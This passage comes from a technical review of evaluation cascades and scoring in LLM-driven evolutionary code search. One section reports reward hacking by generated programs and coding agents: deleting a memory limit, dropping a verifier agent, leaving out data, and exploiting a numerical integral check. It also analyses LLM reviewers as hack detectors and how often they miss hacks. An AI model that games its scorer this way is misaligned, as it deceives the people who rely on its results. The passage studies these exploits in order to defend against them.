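of full scoring. The reported 46.6% and 56.0% understate how far it exceeded this figure, because they are shares of a budget that even full scoring didn't use up. Programs that fail to load cost nothing, and ShinkaEvolve discards them without replacement, while AdaEvolve tries again. Relative to what full scoring actually spent, the cascade used 54.8% of the test runs on ShinkaEvolve and 56.5% on AdaEvolve.

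These figures imply that about 44% and 46% of the valid candidates passed the gate. If promoted candidates had to repeat their first 60 items, the nominal amount of evaluation would be 45% of full scoring, and the implied pass rates would be 35% and 36%, still well above a quarter.

A likely reason is that the threshold comes from past candidates while the population improves. This is an inference, since Luo and colleagues don't explain how they compute the threshold. A search that proposes one program at a time can't know the top quarter of all 80 in advance, so the natural rule is to promote a candidate that ranks in the top quarter of those seen so far. About 25% pass if quality stays the same, but if the average rises by one standard deviation, the next candidate has a 63% chance of passing, because most of the candidates it is ranked against come from the weaker period.

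The pass rate slowly falls again as newer candidates enter the comparison. If scores are normally distributed, and their average rises by one standard deviation after the 20th candidate and then stays there, the rule promotes about 35% of the 80 candidates. This pattern is consistent with the finding by Luo and colleagues that most improvement comes early. A larger improvement would raise the share promoted. Ties would also raise it if the rule promotes every candidate at the threshold, and they are common when related programs answer the same 60 questions.

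The comparison therefore tested a more lenient cascade than its settings suggest. A gate that stopped 75% of the candidates would have used less compute but might have rejected more good programs. The scores in the table can't show how well it would have done.

On ShinkaEvolve, the cascade also saved a smaller share of tokens than of test runs, using 54.8% as many test runs as full scoring but 66.3% as many tokens. Luo and colleagues found that higher-scoring candidates, which a gate promotes, tend to use more tokens per question. On AdaEvolve the token share was 54.5%, but one full-scoring run on HoVer used unusually many tokens, which lowered the cascade's share.

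### Shared items and a common scale

The replays described earlier help explain how partial scoring affects a search. In those replays, the first ten candidates had results on all 300 items, and later ones had results on 60.

Luo and colleagues compared five ways of scoring the later candidates. In the table, close pairs are pairs of candidates whose full scores differ by at most 0.03, and archive regret is how far the ten programs that looked best fell short of the true top ten. "Model" refers to the model that converts partial results to the full-set scale.

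| Items for each candidate | Score | Close pairs in the right order | Archive regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same informative items | model | 73.2% | 0.0043 |
| Same informative items | plain average | 69.8% | 0.0102 |
| Different informative items | model | 67.4% | 0.0056 |
| Same random items | model | 64.9% | 0.0071 |
| Different random items | model | 62.6% | 0.0078 |

Sharing items reduces the noise in comparisons. If both programs' item scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the earlier formula for the variance of the difference between their averages on k shared items simplifies to

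2σ²(1 − ρ) / k

With different items for each program, ρ drops out and the variance is 2σ²/k. Suppose two programs each get about 72% of the questions right, so σ² is about 0.2, and their results have a correlation ρ of 0.6. With 60 items each, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 8.2 percentage points if the items are different and 5.2 if they are the same. To reduce the standard error to 5.2 points with different items, the evaluator would need 150 items for each program.

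The benefit of pairing depends on the correlation between outcomes. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reports the same pattern for simulations that reuse random seeds across alternatives, where pairing helps only if the outcomes are positively correlated. Related programs in an evolving population usually meet this condition, but two programs that solve the task in completely different ways may not.

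In the replays, sharing items added only about two percentage points when the items were random and six when they were informative. The six-point figure probably understates the benefit, because candidates with "different" informative items each got 60 from the same pool of 120, so any two still shared about 30.

The plain average orders close pairs better than most of the alternatives but produces the worst archive in the table. A good program can average far lower on the informative items than on all 300, because the full set includes many easy ones. A new program that gets 60% of the informative items right may therefore be better than an old one that scored 75% on the full set, yet the plain average ranks it lower. The order among the newer programs is still mostly correct because they were all scored on nearly the same items. The errors arise in comparisons with the ten fully scored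 programs.

A cascade creates this kind of mixture at every gate. The distortion is smaller if the first stage uses a random sample of items, which gives an unbiased estimate of the full score, than if it uses especially hard or easy ones. Luo and colleagues don't specify how they chose the cascade's 60 items or what score the archive kept for candidates that failed the gate, so it is unclear how much this problem affected their results.

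### EvalAlloc, step by step

EvalAlloc has no gate during the search. It works as follows.

1. The search scores the first ten valid candidates on all 300 items.
2. From these results, EvalAlloc estimates how informative each item is. If p is the share of candidates that solve an item, the measure is based on 4p(1 − p), which is highest when half of them solve it. After allowing for the small sample, an item that five of the ten solve gets 0.92, and one that all ten solve gets 0.28. EvalAlloc then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty.
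3. It also fits a model of the chance that candidate c solves item i,

   logistic(m + hi + bc + ui·vc)

   where m is a constant, hi reflects how easy the item is and bc how good the candidate is. The vectors ui and vc allow for candidates that are good at different types of item. The item values then stay fixed for the rest of the search, so scores from different times remain comparable.
4. Each later candidate runs on the 54 most informative items, which are the same for all, and on six others that EvalAlloc chooses for that candidate. Its fitness is the average over all 300 items, with the model's predictions in place of the missing 240 results.
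5. After the search, successive halving compares all valid candidates on 30, 60, 120 and finally 300 items, keeping 30, 15, 8 and then one. It reuses every result from the search and runs only the missing tests. In the middle rounds, a refitted model corrects for differences in difficulty between the candidates' items. The last choice rests entirely on observed results.

With 80 valid candidates, the search costs

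(10 × 300 + 70 × 60) / (80 × 300) = 30%

of full scoring. The final selection brought the actual totals to 43.8% on ShinkaEvolve and 46.4% on AdaEvolve.

EvalAlloc's average was higher than that of full scoring by 0.0111 on ShinkaEvolve and 0.0135 on AdaEvolve. Each difference is less than one standard error. But EvalAlloc was ahead in all eight combinations of benchmark and framework, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if the two strategies were equally good. This is better evidence than any single comparison, although several of the leads are tiny. Luo and colleagues also tried other warm-up lengths and search budgets on DROP with ShinkaEvolve, and the defaults did best. If they chose the defaults because of these results, the comparison for that combination is biased towards EvalAlloc.

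EvalAlloc outperformed the cascade in six of the eight combinations and cost less on average. The cascade was slightly better on HoVer in both frameworks.

The ablations, all on ShinkaEvolve, removed one component at a time. Replacing the informative items with random ones lowered the average by 0.0291, to 0.6793, mostly because of lower scores on HotpotQA and HoVer. Skipping the final selection lowered it by 0.0173, and removing the statistical model lowered it by 0.0119. The final-selection result is the most convincing, because it compares different choices from the same search runs and the score fell on all four benchmarks. The other two ablations needed new searches, so differences between seeds also affect their results.

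Removing the model even improved the scores on DROP and IFBench. This is hard to reconcile with the replays, in which plain averages more than doubled the archive regret. But 0.0102 is only about one percentage point, and a replay can't show how a slightly worse archive changes the programs that the language model writes next.

### Noisy scores and the final choice

Luo and colleagues ran each question once with the answering model at temperature zero. Much of the noise in their partial scores therefore came from the choice of questions. Gideoni and colleagues studied the noise between repeated runs on the same questions. Their two-level cascade reduces this noise by giving the best 20% of scaffolds extra runs.

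Gideoni and colleagues attribute the noise partly to cost. Testing one scaffold typically costs $1 to $10, so searches tend to use only about 100 question runs per candidate, including repetitions. They recommend at least 300 question runs for an expensive evaluation. They also recommend stricter cascades as the number of scaffolds grows, but give no fixed schedule. They saw no need for a cascade for programming contests, where scores varied little between runs.

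Gideoni and colleagues also propose changing how the last stage compares candidates. In their example, one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the rest of the time. The second has the higher mean, 20.8%, but loses to the first in nine out of ten comparisons. They therefore prefer the "probability of dominance", the chance that a candidate beats all its rivals in a single comparison.

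Choosing a scaffold by its probability of dominance makes sense if a user needs reliable results from each run. If the user runs the scaffold many times and cares about the total number of correct answers, the mean is the better criterion, and using the probability of dominance would lead to the wrong choice. Gideoni and colleagues used the cascade and this measure together, so their result can't show how much either one contributed. Because they also used independent sampling, it can't show how a cascade changes a search in which scores determine the parents.

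*Feedback Over Form* (2026) found a similar problem in an evolutionary search for code-generation pipelines. When the researchers averaged five runs instead of using one, scores in the main configurations fell by 5 to 7%. The search used 25 problems per generation, so one lucky answer could raise a score by four percentage points.

Selection inflates scores further when a search reuses the same items for many generations. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of items. They also scored the instructions on 600 separate items. After 11 to 20 generations, the score on the selection set had risen 13.6 percentage points more than the score on the separate items when the selection set had 16 items, 7.2 points more with 64 and 1.7 more with 256. The last two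 sizes are close to the 60 and 300 items in the cascade's two stages. The figures may not apply to scaffolds, but they suggest that the second stage can remove much of the inflation for candidates that reach it.

Hu and Tang also tried confirming each step during the search. They chose the best rewrite on one half of the items and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. Over whole runs, this was no better than accepting every apparent improvement. This doesn't necessarily contradict the benefit of EvalAlloc's final selection, because splitting the items leaves fewer for each decision during the search, while EvalAlloc adds tests after the search has produced its candidates.

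### Using the savings for more candidates

Luo and colleagues gave every strategy 80 proposals, so the strategies that needed less evaluation per proposal left much of the budget unused. *AdaEva* compares strategies under the same evaluation budget, so those that need less evaluation per candidate can try more candidates. It covers three search frameworks on problems such as bin packing, delivery routing and factory scheduling, with five seeds for each setting.

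The experiments compare two adaptive methods with testing every candidate on a fixed number of instances (one, a quarter, half or all of them). The first adaptive method is successive halving. The second, racing, starts with five instances and adds one at a time. After each addition, it drops the candidates that a statistical test identifies as clearly worse. The adaptive methods examined 2.5 to 10.1 times as many candidates as full scoring did.

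On new instances, full scoring ranked last or second to last in 11 of the 12 combinations of framework, problem and language model outside BBOB, a benchmark for methods that minimise mathematical functions. Racing had the best average rank in 8 of the 14 combinations, including the two on BBOB in the total. The results are ranks, so they don't show how large the improvements were. The budget also excludes the model calls for the additional candidates, which could cancel out the saving when calls take a lot of time or money and tests take little.

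No fixed test size worked well on every problem. In bin packing, the candidates ranked in the same order on every instance, so testing on one instance was often enough. On BBOB, a candidate's score varied greatly from one function to the next, and testing on a single function gave the worst results. Full scoring came third of the six strategies there, behind both adaptive methods. A cascade with a small first stage seems safest when programs rank in a similar order on each test item. Users can check whether they do by fully scoring a few early candidates.

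Comparing final scores doesn't show how many good candidates a gate rejected. *EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from EvalAlloc, addresses this problem. It runs on ShinkaEvolve and evolves scaffolds for the 30 AIME questions from 2024. A language model decides whether each candidate gets full scoring, a short test on the first eight questions, or no test. The system then fully scores a random 30% of the candidates it would otherwise have skipped and uses the results to revise its rules.

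In one run, the system learned a rule that candidates with at most two correct answers out of eight rarely do well in full scoring. It recorded 15 cases that supported this rule and three that contradicted it. These weren't a random sample of such candidates, so three in 18 is only a rough estimate of the false-rejection rate. But some errors are inevitable with so few questions. If the eight questions were typical of the full 30, a scaffold with a true accuracy of 40% would get two or fewer right about 32% of the time.

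With the same number of full evaluations, the system averaged 39.6% accuracy, compared with 35.3% for ShinkaEvolve when it fully scored every candidate. The standard deviations over five seeds were 6.8 and 2.6 percentage points, so this difference is uncertain too. Dai and colleagues measured final accuracy on the same 30 questions that guided the search, so part of the gain may come from lucky scores.

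## Programs that gamed the scorer and the checks added in response

CacheCraft's programs scored well because of a gap in the evaluator, so extra test items could not expose them. Researchers have reported similar reward hacking in searches for computer-systems algorithms, mathematical functions and circle packings.

### A team of agents without its verifier

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and a third framework, GEPA, on ten performance problems from computer-systems research. In one problem, the search rewrites a team of LLM agents that develop software together. Some candidates "bypassed one stage of the evaluation pipeline" and scored well without doing the full task.

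This sounds as if the programs got past a gate in a cascade, but the stage was probably a step in the agents' own work. An appendix describes what seems to be the same incident. An LLM labels the failures in the team's work, and the evaluator computes

score = 1 / (1 + F)

where F is the number of failures. Some of the labels are for failures of verification, and a team that verifies nothing can't fail at it. In a configuration that let the search change the number and types of agents, it removed the agent that verified the work. If this lowers F from 4 to 2, to take invented numbers, the score rises from 0.20 to 0.33 even if the software gets worse.

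The team without a verifier produced worse software, succeeding 30% of the time on a benchmark of programming tasks, compared with 40% for the original team. Two configurations with different limits on what the search could change reached 47% and 53%.

Cheng and colleagues don't identify the bypassed stage, so the link between the two passages is an inference. Their published OpenEvolve settings, which turn the cascade off, support this inference. GEPA requires a candidate to improve on a few examples before full validation, but nothing in the paper connects that gate to this incident.

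The evaluator should have included a stage that tested whether the software worked before the search chose parents. Cheng and colleagues report no change to this evaluator, but they recommend carefully controlling which parts of the program the search may change.

### Full rewrites and limited edits

Programs also gamed the scorer in three of the other problems. One concerns mixture-of-experts models, which are language models with many subnetworks ("experts") that must be spread across GPUs.

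| Problem | What the evaluator rewarded | What the program did | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading experts across GPUs | even load, short running time | gave 97% of experts zero weight | every expert has at least one copy |
| Placing several models on shared GPUs | low peak demand relative to free memory | deleted the memory limit, caught the resulting error and continued | memory use, recomputed outside the program |
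| Sending data to several cloud regions | low transfer cost | left out part of the data, which cut the cost by 90% | every destination received all the data |

Each check is a simple count or sum that could run in the earliest stage, before any performance scoring. Cheng and colleagues added the check in the first row and addressed the other two problems by limiting what the model could edit.

Both hacks came from runs in which the model could rewrite the whole file. With limited edits, the model replaces only selected passages, and the memory limit can be in a part of the file that it may not change. Cheng and colleagues observed that full rewrites made reward hacking significantly more frequent and more subtle, but they give no counts for either kind of edit. Their list of failure types, based on 420 traces judged by an LLM, includes reward hacking but not its frequency. The published OpenEvolve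 settings allow only limited edits, so the hacks with full rewrites apparently came from other runs, and the paper doesn't give the number of those runs.

The explanation is plausible even without numbers, but limiting edits protects the fixed code only if the framework enforces the limits, and OpenEvolve did not enforce them in CacheCraft's long run. Limits also can't help when the fault is in code the model is supposed to change. A function that assigns weights to experts can assign zeros without touching anything else, so the evaluator still has to check the function's output.

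Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites when the search needs more variety. Before switching to full rewrites, the user should remove from the file any code that the search has no reason to change.

### A numerical check with gaps

Georgiev and colleagues describe the choice of verifier, the code that checks and scores a mathematical construction, as critical to AlphaEvolve's results. They found that smooth scores can guide the search better than counts. When they looked for cylinders that all touch each other, for example, a score based on distances worked better than a count of touching cylinders. They also found that AlphaEvolve can exploit evaluators that rely on answers from cheap language models.

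The first problem they tried shows how AlphaEvolve exploits a numerical approximation. The task is to find a function f that overlaps strongly with every copy of itself shifted by a distance t between 0 and 1. For a function that is never negative, the score is the smallest value over all these shifts of

∫ f(x)·f(x+t) dx / (∫ f(x) dx)²

Mathematicians had proved that no function can score above 0.411, and the best known score was about 0.37. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator approximated the integrals numerically. The search always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the approximation and got an impossibly high score.

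The paper doesn't show these functions, but a simple example illustrates this type of fault. Suppose an evaluator tests only the shifts 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1. Let f consist of 200 spikes of height 1, each 0.001 wide, that start 0.01 apart. Every tested shift moves spikes exactly onto other spikes. The smallest overlap among these shifts is 0.1, at t = 1, where 100 pairs coincide. The area under f is 0.2, so the score is 0.1/0.04 = 2.5, six times the proven limit. But at t = 0.005 no spikes overlap, so the true score is zero.

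A later stage with a finer grid would catch this function, but the search could then find spikes that match the finer grid.

The stricter replacement is to accept only bounded step functions whose steps all have the same width h. If the steps have heights a1, a2 and so on, the overlap at a shift of k steps is

h · (a1·a(1+k) + a2·a(2+k) + …)

The overlap changes linearly between shifts of a whole number of steps, so its smallest value always occurs at one of those shifts (provided that 1 is a multiple of h). The evaluator can therefore find the minimum from a finite list of sums, which leaves no untested shifts for a program to exploit. This check takes little enough computation to run on every candidate.

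Georgiev and colleagues say they would use step functions if they tried the problem again, but they don't report a new run. Step functions did work on related problems, including one where AlphaEvolve lowered the best upper bound from 1.5099 to 1.5032.

Exact checks can also be slow. For another problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast verifier they call "leaky", which used floating-point numbers, with a slower one that used exact fractions. They don't report how often the fast one was wrong.

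### Vesper's second agent

Adding a missing rule can fix the faults described so far. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tested a method for catching hacks that nobody has foreseen. In their system, Vesper, the candidates are written by coding agents that can read files, run programs and fix errors. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Candidates that fail this review cannot become parents.

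The task was the 26-circle packing problem that AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve had also attempted. Each setting had two runs of 40 million tokens each. In some settings, the agents could also search a database of earlier attempts. The table shows results for GPT-5.2-Codex, the stronger of two models, with counts averaged over the two runs.

| Review | Database | Candidates | Flagged as hacks | Best valid score |
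|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 568 | 92 (16.6%) | 2.63110 |
| yes | no | 338 | 26 (7.8%) | 2.63599 |
| no | yes | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| no | no | 452 | – | 2.63599 |

The text of the paper gives slightly different figures for the second row, 29 hacks among 352 candidates.

Without review, the highest raw scores were above 10 billion. Ishibashi and colleagues removed all scores above 3 before picking the best valid one. The cut-off could be lower. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, so the sum of 26 radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. A cut-off like this takes almost no computing time, but it misses a hack that scores 2.7.

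Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that review improved the search with the stronger model. The best valid scores don't support this, since review made no difference when the agents lacked the database, and the score was lower with review when they had it. But the task was too easy to show much benefit. The stronger model reached AlphaEvolve's level after about 3.9 million tokens, a tenth of the budget, so hacks could have ruined the rest of a run without lowering its best valid score.

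The review reduced throughput. With the same token budget, the search produced about a quarter fewer candidates, and the runs took 20.0 hours, compared with 17.1 without the database. Part of this difference may be chance, since each setting had only two runs.

Review probably cost little. The reviewer used GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, which cost $1.05 per million tokens, compared with $9.77 for the main model. Without the database, review added about 29,000 tokens per candidate, or about 10 million for 338 candidates, which would cost about $10 if the reviewer used all of them. The paper's estimate of $391 per run seems to apply the higher price to every token.

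It is unclear how accurate the reviewer was. The paper doesn't report how many hacks it missed or how many valid programs it flagged. If the reviewer catches each hack with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n hacks gets through is

1 − dⁿ

If a reviewer has a 95% chance (d) of catching each hack and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of 26 hacks is 74%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a reviewer that misses one trick will probably miss its variations too. The search could then favour the hacks that the reviewer can't recognise. Georgiev and colleagues' experience with cheap language models in evaluators is a reason to take this risk seriously.

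The reviewer flagged no candidates from the weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, and Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more. The runs without review support this conclusion, because the weaker model's highest raw scores all came from plausible packings. File access may also matter, since Vesper's agents work in a repository that initially contains the evaluation code. When the same GPT-5.2-Codex ran in OpenEvolve, which gives it no file access, none of its roughly 1,500 candidates per run scored above 3.

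For circle packing, a check that the agents can't modify would be a more dependable defence. It would have to test 325 pairs of circles for overlap and whether each circle lies inside the square. A reviewer is more useful when a requirement is hard to express in code, such as that a program should compute its answer instead of storing it.

### High scores without any gaming

A program can score much worse on new data without having cheated. *EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) evolved programs that rank hotels in search results. During the search, the evaluator trained each candidate on 8,000 queries and scored it on a small validation set. Broken candidates got a fitness of zero, and the error message went into the next prompt. In a separate audit, Patel and Patel rescored the selected programs on about 60,000 queries that the search had not used.

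Their first set of runs changed only the formula that guides the ranking model's training. Scores rose steadily during the search, but on the new queries the final programs gained only 0.0004 to 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measurement error during the search was 0.007 to 0.009, so the search had mostly selected programs that scored well by chance. Enlarging the validation set from 1,600 to 6,000 queries did help here, halving the error and tripling the gain that remained in the audit.

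In a second set of runs, the search could change the whole ranking program, including the features it calculated from the data. This created a risk of leakage, in which a feature contains information about the answers the model is supposed to predict. When Patel and Patel built a candidate by hand, a feature based on each hotel's past booking rate lowered the ranking score by 0.10, because the model memorised its own training answers. Leaving each row's own answer out of the rate increased the drop to 0.13. Only rates calculated from other groups of queries were safe.

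The evaluator therefore let candidates use booking data only through fixed functions with this safeguard built in. About 70% of the gains from these runs remained after the audit, and all three final programs beat a carefully tuned standard method. Patel and Patel didn't run the search without the safeguard, so its contribution is unknown. The leaks they found lowered the score, so selection would not have favoured them anyway.

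### How one hack spreads

Under Vesper's published settings, a hack could quickly take over the archive if there were no review. The archive has five islands with up to five programs each. On a full island, the search picks the best program (the top 20%) as the parent 70% of the time and one of the other four the rest of the time. A program with a score of 10 billion would immediately become the parent of 70% of the new candidates on its island.

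Suppose that every child of a hack inherits the exploit and replaces the weakest valid program. If j of the five programs are hacks, the chance that the next parent is one of them is

0.7 + 0.3·(j − 1)/4

Once the original hack arrives, hacks fill all five places after an average of five more candidates on that island. Every 50 candidates, the search also copies the best programs to neighbouring islands. If both neighbours receive a copy, the hack reaches all five islands within 100 candidates.

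Real hacks may spread more slowly, because an agent can remove an exploit while improving a program. But once hacks fill the archive, selection can no longer favour better programs, as in CacheCraft, and valid programs may disappear.

### Where to put the strict check

Checking only the final winner uses the least computation. It works well when the loose check can be wrong by only a small amount, as in ShinkaEvolve's circle packing. In a search for polynomials with coefficients of 1 or −1, Georgiev and colleagues measured each polynomial at a limited number of points and used more points after the search. Unlike the functions in the overlap problem, polynomials of a given degree can oscillate only so fast, so with enough points the first measurement can't be far off.

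If the winner fails its check, the user can go down the ranking to look for a valid program. This requires a record of all candidates, because the archive may contain only hacks by then. The user can recover a good program from early in the run this way, but the computation used on descendants of the hack is still lost.

Quick checks, such as whether every expert has a copy, can run on every candidate. Slow checks are harder to justify for every candidate because most never become parents. The search can instead run slow checks only on candidates whose scores qualify them for the archive, so any hack that would otherwise enter is still checked. The check has to happen before the candidate replaces another program or appears in a prompt.

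Suppose a search scores 1,000 candidates at 10 minutes each, a strict check takes 5 minutes, and 20% of candidates enter the archive.

| Which programs get the strict check | Checking time |
|---|---|
| every candidate | 5,000 minutes |
| candidates about to enter the archive | 1,000 minutes |
| final winner | 5 minutes |

If a hack takes over halfway through the search, checking only the winner wastes the remaining 500 evaluations, or 5,000 minutes. Checking programs before they enter the archive takes 1,000 minutes, so it saves time on average if the chance of such a takeover is above about 20%. A chance that high seems likely with strong coding agents, because impossible scores appeared in both of Vesper's settings without review.

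Tests on held-out data should stay at the end of the cascade, even if they are quick, because the search can overfit to them with repeated use. A rule such as "every expert has a copy" is still just as strict after 1,000 uses, so it can be checked earlier.

A program that fails a check can be sent back to the model for repair. Cheng and colleagues added automatic retries to OpenEvolve, and in one run the model repaired a program that had exceeded its 600-second limit. The new version took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run. When a program breaks a rule, the feedback can specify exactly what to fix. Giving the model an LLM reviewer's explanation is riskier, because it may also help the model write a hack that the reviewer won't notice.

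## How thresholds and stage order trade throughput against exploitability

If a program must pass every gate and only its full score counts afterwards, adding an early gate can't get a bad program accepted, because full scoring still rejects everything it did before. The new gate can only stop more programs, including some good ones. This is true however weak the gate is, even if it passes candidates at random.

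But the argument assumes a fixed list of candidates and covers only which programs are acceptable. A gate can still change which one wins. Suppose full scoring gives a good program 0.90 and gives 0.88 to a program that games the test undetected. The good program wins unless a gate rejects it, in which case the search returns the gamed one. An evolutionary search also doesn't have a fixed list. It can use the saved compute to try more candidates, and the accepted programs influence what the model writes next.

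### A thousand candidates and two thresholds

In an invented example, a search produces 1,000 candidate programs. Ten do the task well, 940 do it poorly, and 50 are exploiters, which get a high early score without doing the task. The early test takes 1 unit of compute per candidate and full scoring takes 100. A loose gate passes 90% of the good programs and 20% of the poor ones, while a strict gate passes 60% of the good and 2% of the poor. Both pass all the exploiters, whose early scores are well above either threshold. Full scoring then accepts every good program that reaches it and rejects every poor one and 90% of the exploiters.

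| | No gate | Loose gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good programs fully scored | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Exploiters fully scored | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Poor programs fully scored | 940 | 188 | 19 |
| Total cost | 100,000 | 25,700 | about 8,500 |
| Exploiters among fully scored programs | 5% | 20% | 67% |
| Good programs accepted | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Exploiters accepted | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiters among accepted programs | 33% | 36% | 45% |

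With the strict gate, exploiters make up two thirds of the programs that reach full scoring, but the search accepts five exploiters in every column. Their share of the accepted programs rises only because the gates stop good programs.

The comparison changes if the search uses the units it saves to process more candidates. With 100,000 units and the loose gate, it processes about 3,900 candidates and accepts 35 good programs and 19 exploiters. With the strict gate, it processes about 11,800 and accepts 71 good programs and 59 exploiters. The strict gate therefore yields seven times as many good programs as no gate, and twelve times as many exploiters. These figures leave out the model calls, and including them would reduce the advantage of both gates.

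This may be a good tradeoff if someone inspects the accepted programs afterwards. It is a bad one if the search keeps only the highest-scoring program and exploiters tend to score highest, because a single accepted exploiter can then determine the result. Even without a gate, the chance that at least one of the 50 exploiters gets through full scoring is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. To bring that chance down to 10%, full scoring could miss no more than about one exploiter in 475. With the strict gate and the same total budget, the search processes more candidates and generates about 590 exploiters, so full scoring would have to be stricter still, missing no more than about one in 5,600.

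### When a weak gate makes gaming easier

A weak early stage does more harm when its score remains in use after the gate, as in OpenEvolve's archive and CacheCraft's fitness formula. In the example, exploiters make up 45% of the possible parents if only accepted programs can become parents, and 67% if every program that passes the strict gate can. Dai and colleagues avoid this in EvoAlloc, where the short test on eight exam questions only determines whether a scaffold gets full scoring. A scaffold without a full score can't become a parent.

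The example also assumes that full scoring catches 90% of exploiters even though all of them passed the gate. If full scoring has the same gap as the early test, as it did in CacheCraft, all 50 exploiters may pass. With the strict gate, they would then outnumber the good programs 50 to 6.

Accepted exploiters also affect the next generation. Suppose the search picks parents evenly from the accepted programs, and half of an exploiter's children inherit its trick. The share of exploiters then rises from 5% to at least 17% in the next generation without a gate, and to at least 23% with the strict gate. The acceptance argument no longer applies, because the gate has changed which candidates it receives.

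Selection can push a search towards candidates that pass an early test even if the prompts don't mention it. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with green fluorescent protein. They fitted a model that takes little compute to proteins close to the natural one, then used it to guide a search through a wider range of variants. The predicted scores rose to about 5.6, while the measured fluorescence of the selected proteins fell to about 2.9, because the search moved towards variants whose fluorescence the model overestimated.

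Detailed feedback probably speeds this up, because a language model that sees the early test's items or error messages can write programs to fit them. Telling the model that its scores come from only part of the test is not a reliable remedy. When *AdaEva* tried this on the BBOB benchmark, the results were about 15% worse than with the usual prompt.

The last danger is that the user weakens full scoring because the gate already seems to reject most bad programs. In the example, halving the units used for full scoring behind the strict gate would save about 3,700 units. If the weaker version caught only 60% of exploiters, the search would accept 20 of them and 6 good programs. The units saved by the gate are better used to strengthen the last stage. An extra check that uses 200 units for each of the 75 survivors would bring the total to about 23,500, less than a quarter of the total without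 a gate. If this check raised the share of exploiters caught to 99%, the search would accept an average of about one exploiter every two runs.

### Which filter should run first

A cascade often has several cheap filters before full scoring. Let filters A and B cost cA and cB per candidate and reject shares rA and rB of the candidates. The expected cost per candidate is

A first: cA + (1 − rA)·cB
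B first: cB + (1 − rB)·cA

A should go first if the upper line is smaller, which simplifies to

cA / rA < cB / rB

The ratio is the average compute used to reject one candidate. If the filters are independent, running them from the lowest ratio to the highest uses the least compute, however many there are. Swapping two adjacent filters doesn't change which candidates reach the pair or which ones pass both, so any swap that puts the lower ratio first reduces the total compute.

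Running the filter that takes the least compute first doesn't always minimize total compute. Suppose an LLM reviewer takes 4 units of compute per candidate and rejects 5% of candidates, while a small test takes 10 units and rejects 80%. The test has the lower ratio of compute to rejection rate, 12.5 versus 80, so it should run first. That order takes an average of 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 10.8 units per candidate, compared with 4 + 0.95 × 10 = 13.5 when the reviewer runs first.

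The same 19% of candidates pass in both orders. The order affects throughput but not exploitability if each filter's result for a candidate is the same at any position and the search doesn't use partly checked candidates. A check for a rare kind of hack rejects few candidates, which is a reason to run it late. It can therefore run late without making the search more exploitable, as long as it runs before the candidate enters the archive.

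Filters often overlap. For example, a program that crashes on small inputs will probably fail an output check too. This overlap can change the best order when there are three filters, but not when there are two, because then the compute used depends only on how many candidates the first filter rejects.

| Filter | Cost | Rejects | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| B | 2 | 50% | 4 |
| C | 3 | 40% | 7.5 |

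If the filters are independent, the order A, B, C takes 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.75 units. But if B rejects exactly the candidates that A rejects, B removes no more candidates and the total rises to 3.5. Dropping B then lowers the total to 2.5, and the same candidates pass.

The user should therefore measure each rejection rate on the candidates that actually reach the filter. One method is to run the filter with the lowest ratio first, measure the others again on the candidates that pass it, and repeat. This doesn't always find the best order, but four filters have only 24 possible orders, and a log of a few hundred candidates that went through every filter is enough to estimate how much compute each order would use. The rates can change during a search, so the user may have to repeat the comparison.

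Safety can justify putting a stage earlier than its ratio suggests. Suppose a scan for dangerous code takes 1 unit and rejects 1% of candidates, for a ratio of 100. The rule would put the small test first, but the small test has to run the code. If one candidate in 1,000 would do damage that takes 5,000 units to repair, running unscanned code adds an average of 5 units per candidate. Testing first then takes an average of 10 + 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 15.2 units, while scanning first takes 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, assuming the scan catches the dangerous program.

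Some damage, such as leaked data, can't sensibly be quantified. When such damage is possible, the scan should come first regardless of its ratio, and the program should still run in isolation because the scan can miss problems. Google Cloud's recommended gates follow this order.

### Small test suites can be strong gates

An early test can be small without being weak. *Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes TeSearch, which evolves test suites that are both short and sensitive to changes in a program. TeSearch scores each suite by how much of the code it runs and how many small artificial faults it detects. Suites compete only with others of similar size, so a large suite can't displace a small one just by containing more tests.

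The researchers tested these suites as gates for an AI coding agent that rewrites parts of its own code. GPT-5.4 wrote revisions of eight modules, some meant to preserve the module's behaviour and others to change it. 470 revisions remained after two people checked them.

| | Tests already in the repository | TeSearch suites |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected, of 217 revisions that changed behaviour | 25.3% | 59.9% |
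| Rejected, of 253 revisions that preserved it | 0% | 4.0% |
| Time per decision | 5.9 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

On this mixture of revisions, the repository's tests reject about 12% and the TeSearch suites about 30%. The repository's tests therefore take 50 seconds per rejection and the TeSearch suites take 12, so by the ordering rule the TeSearch suites should run first. These times exclude the 50 model calls TeSearch makes to write each module's suite, but a search can reuse the suite for every revision.

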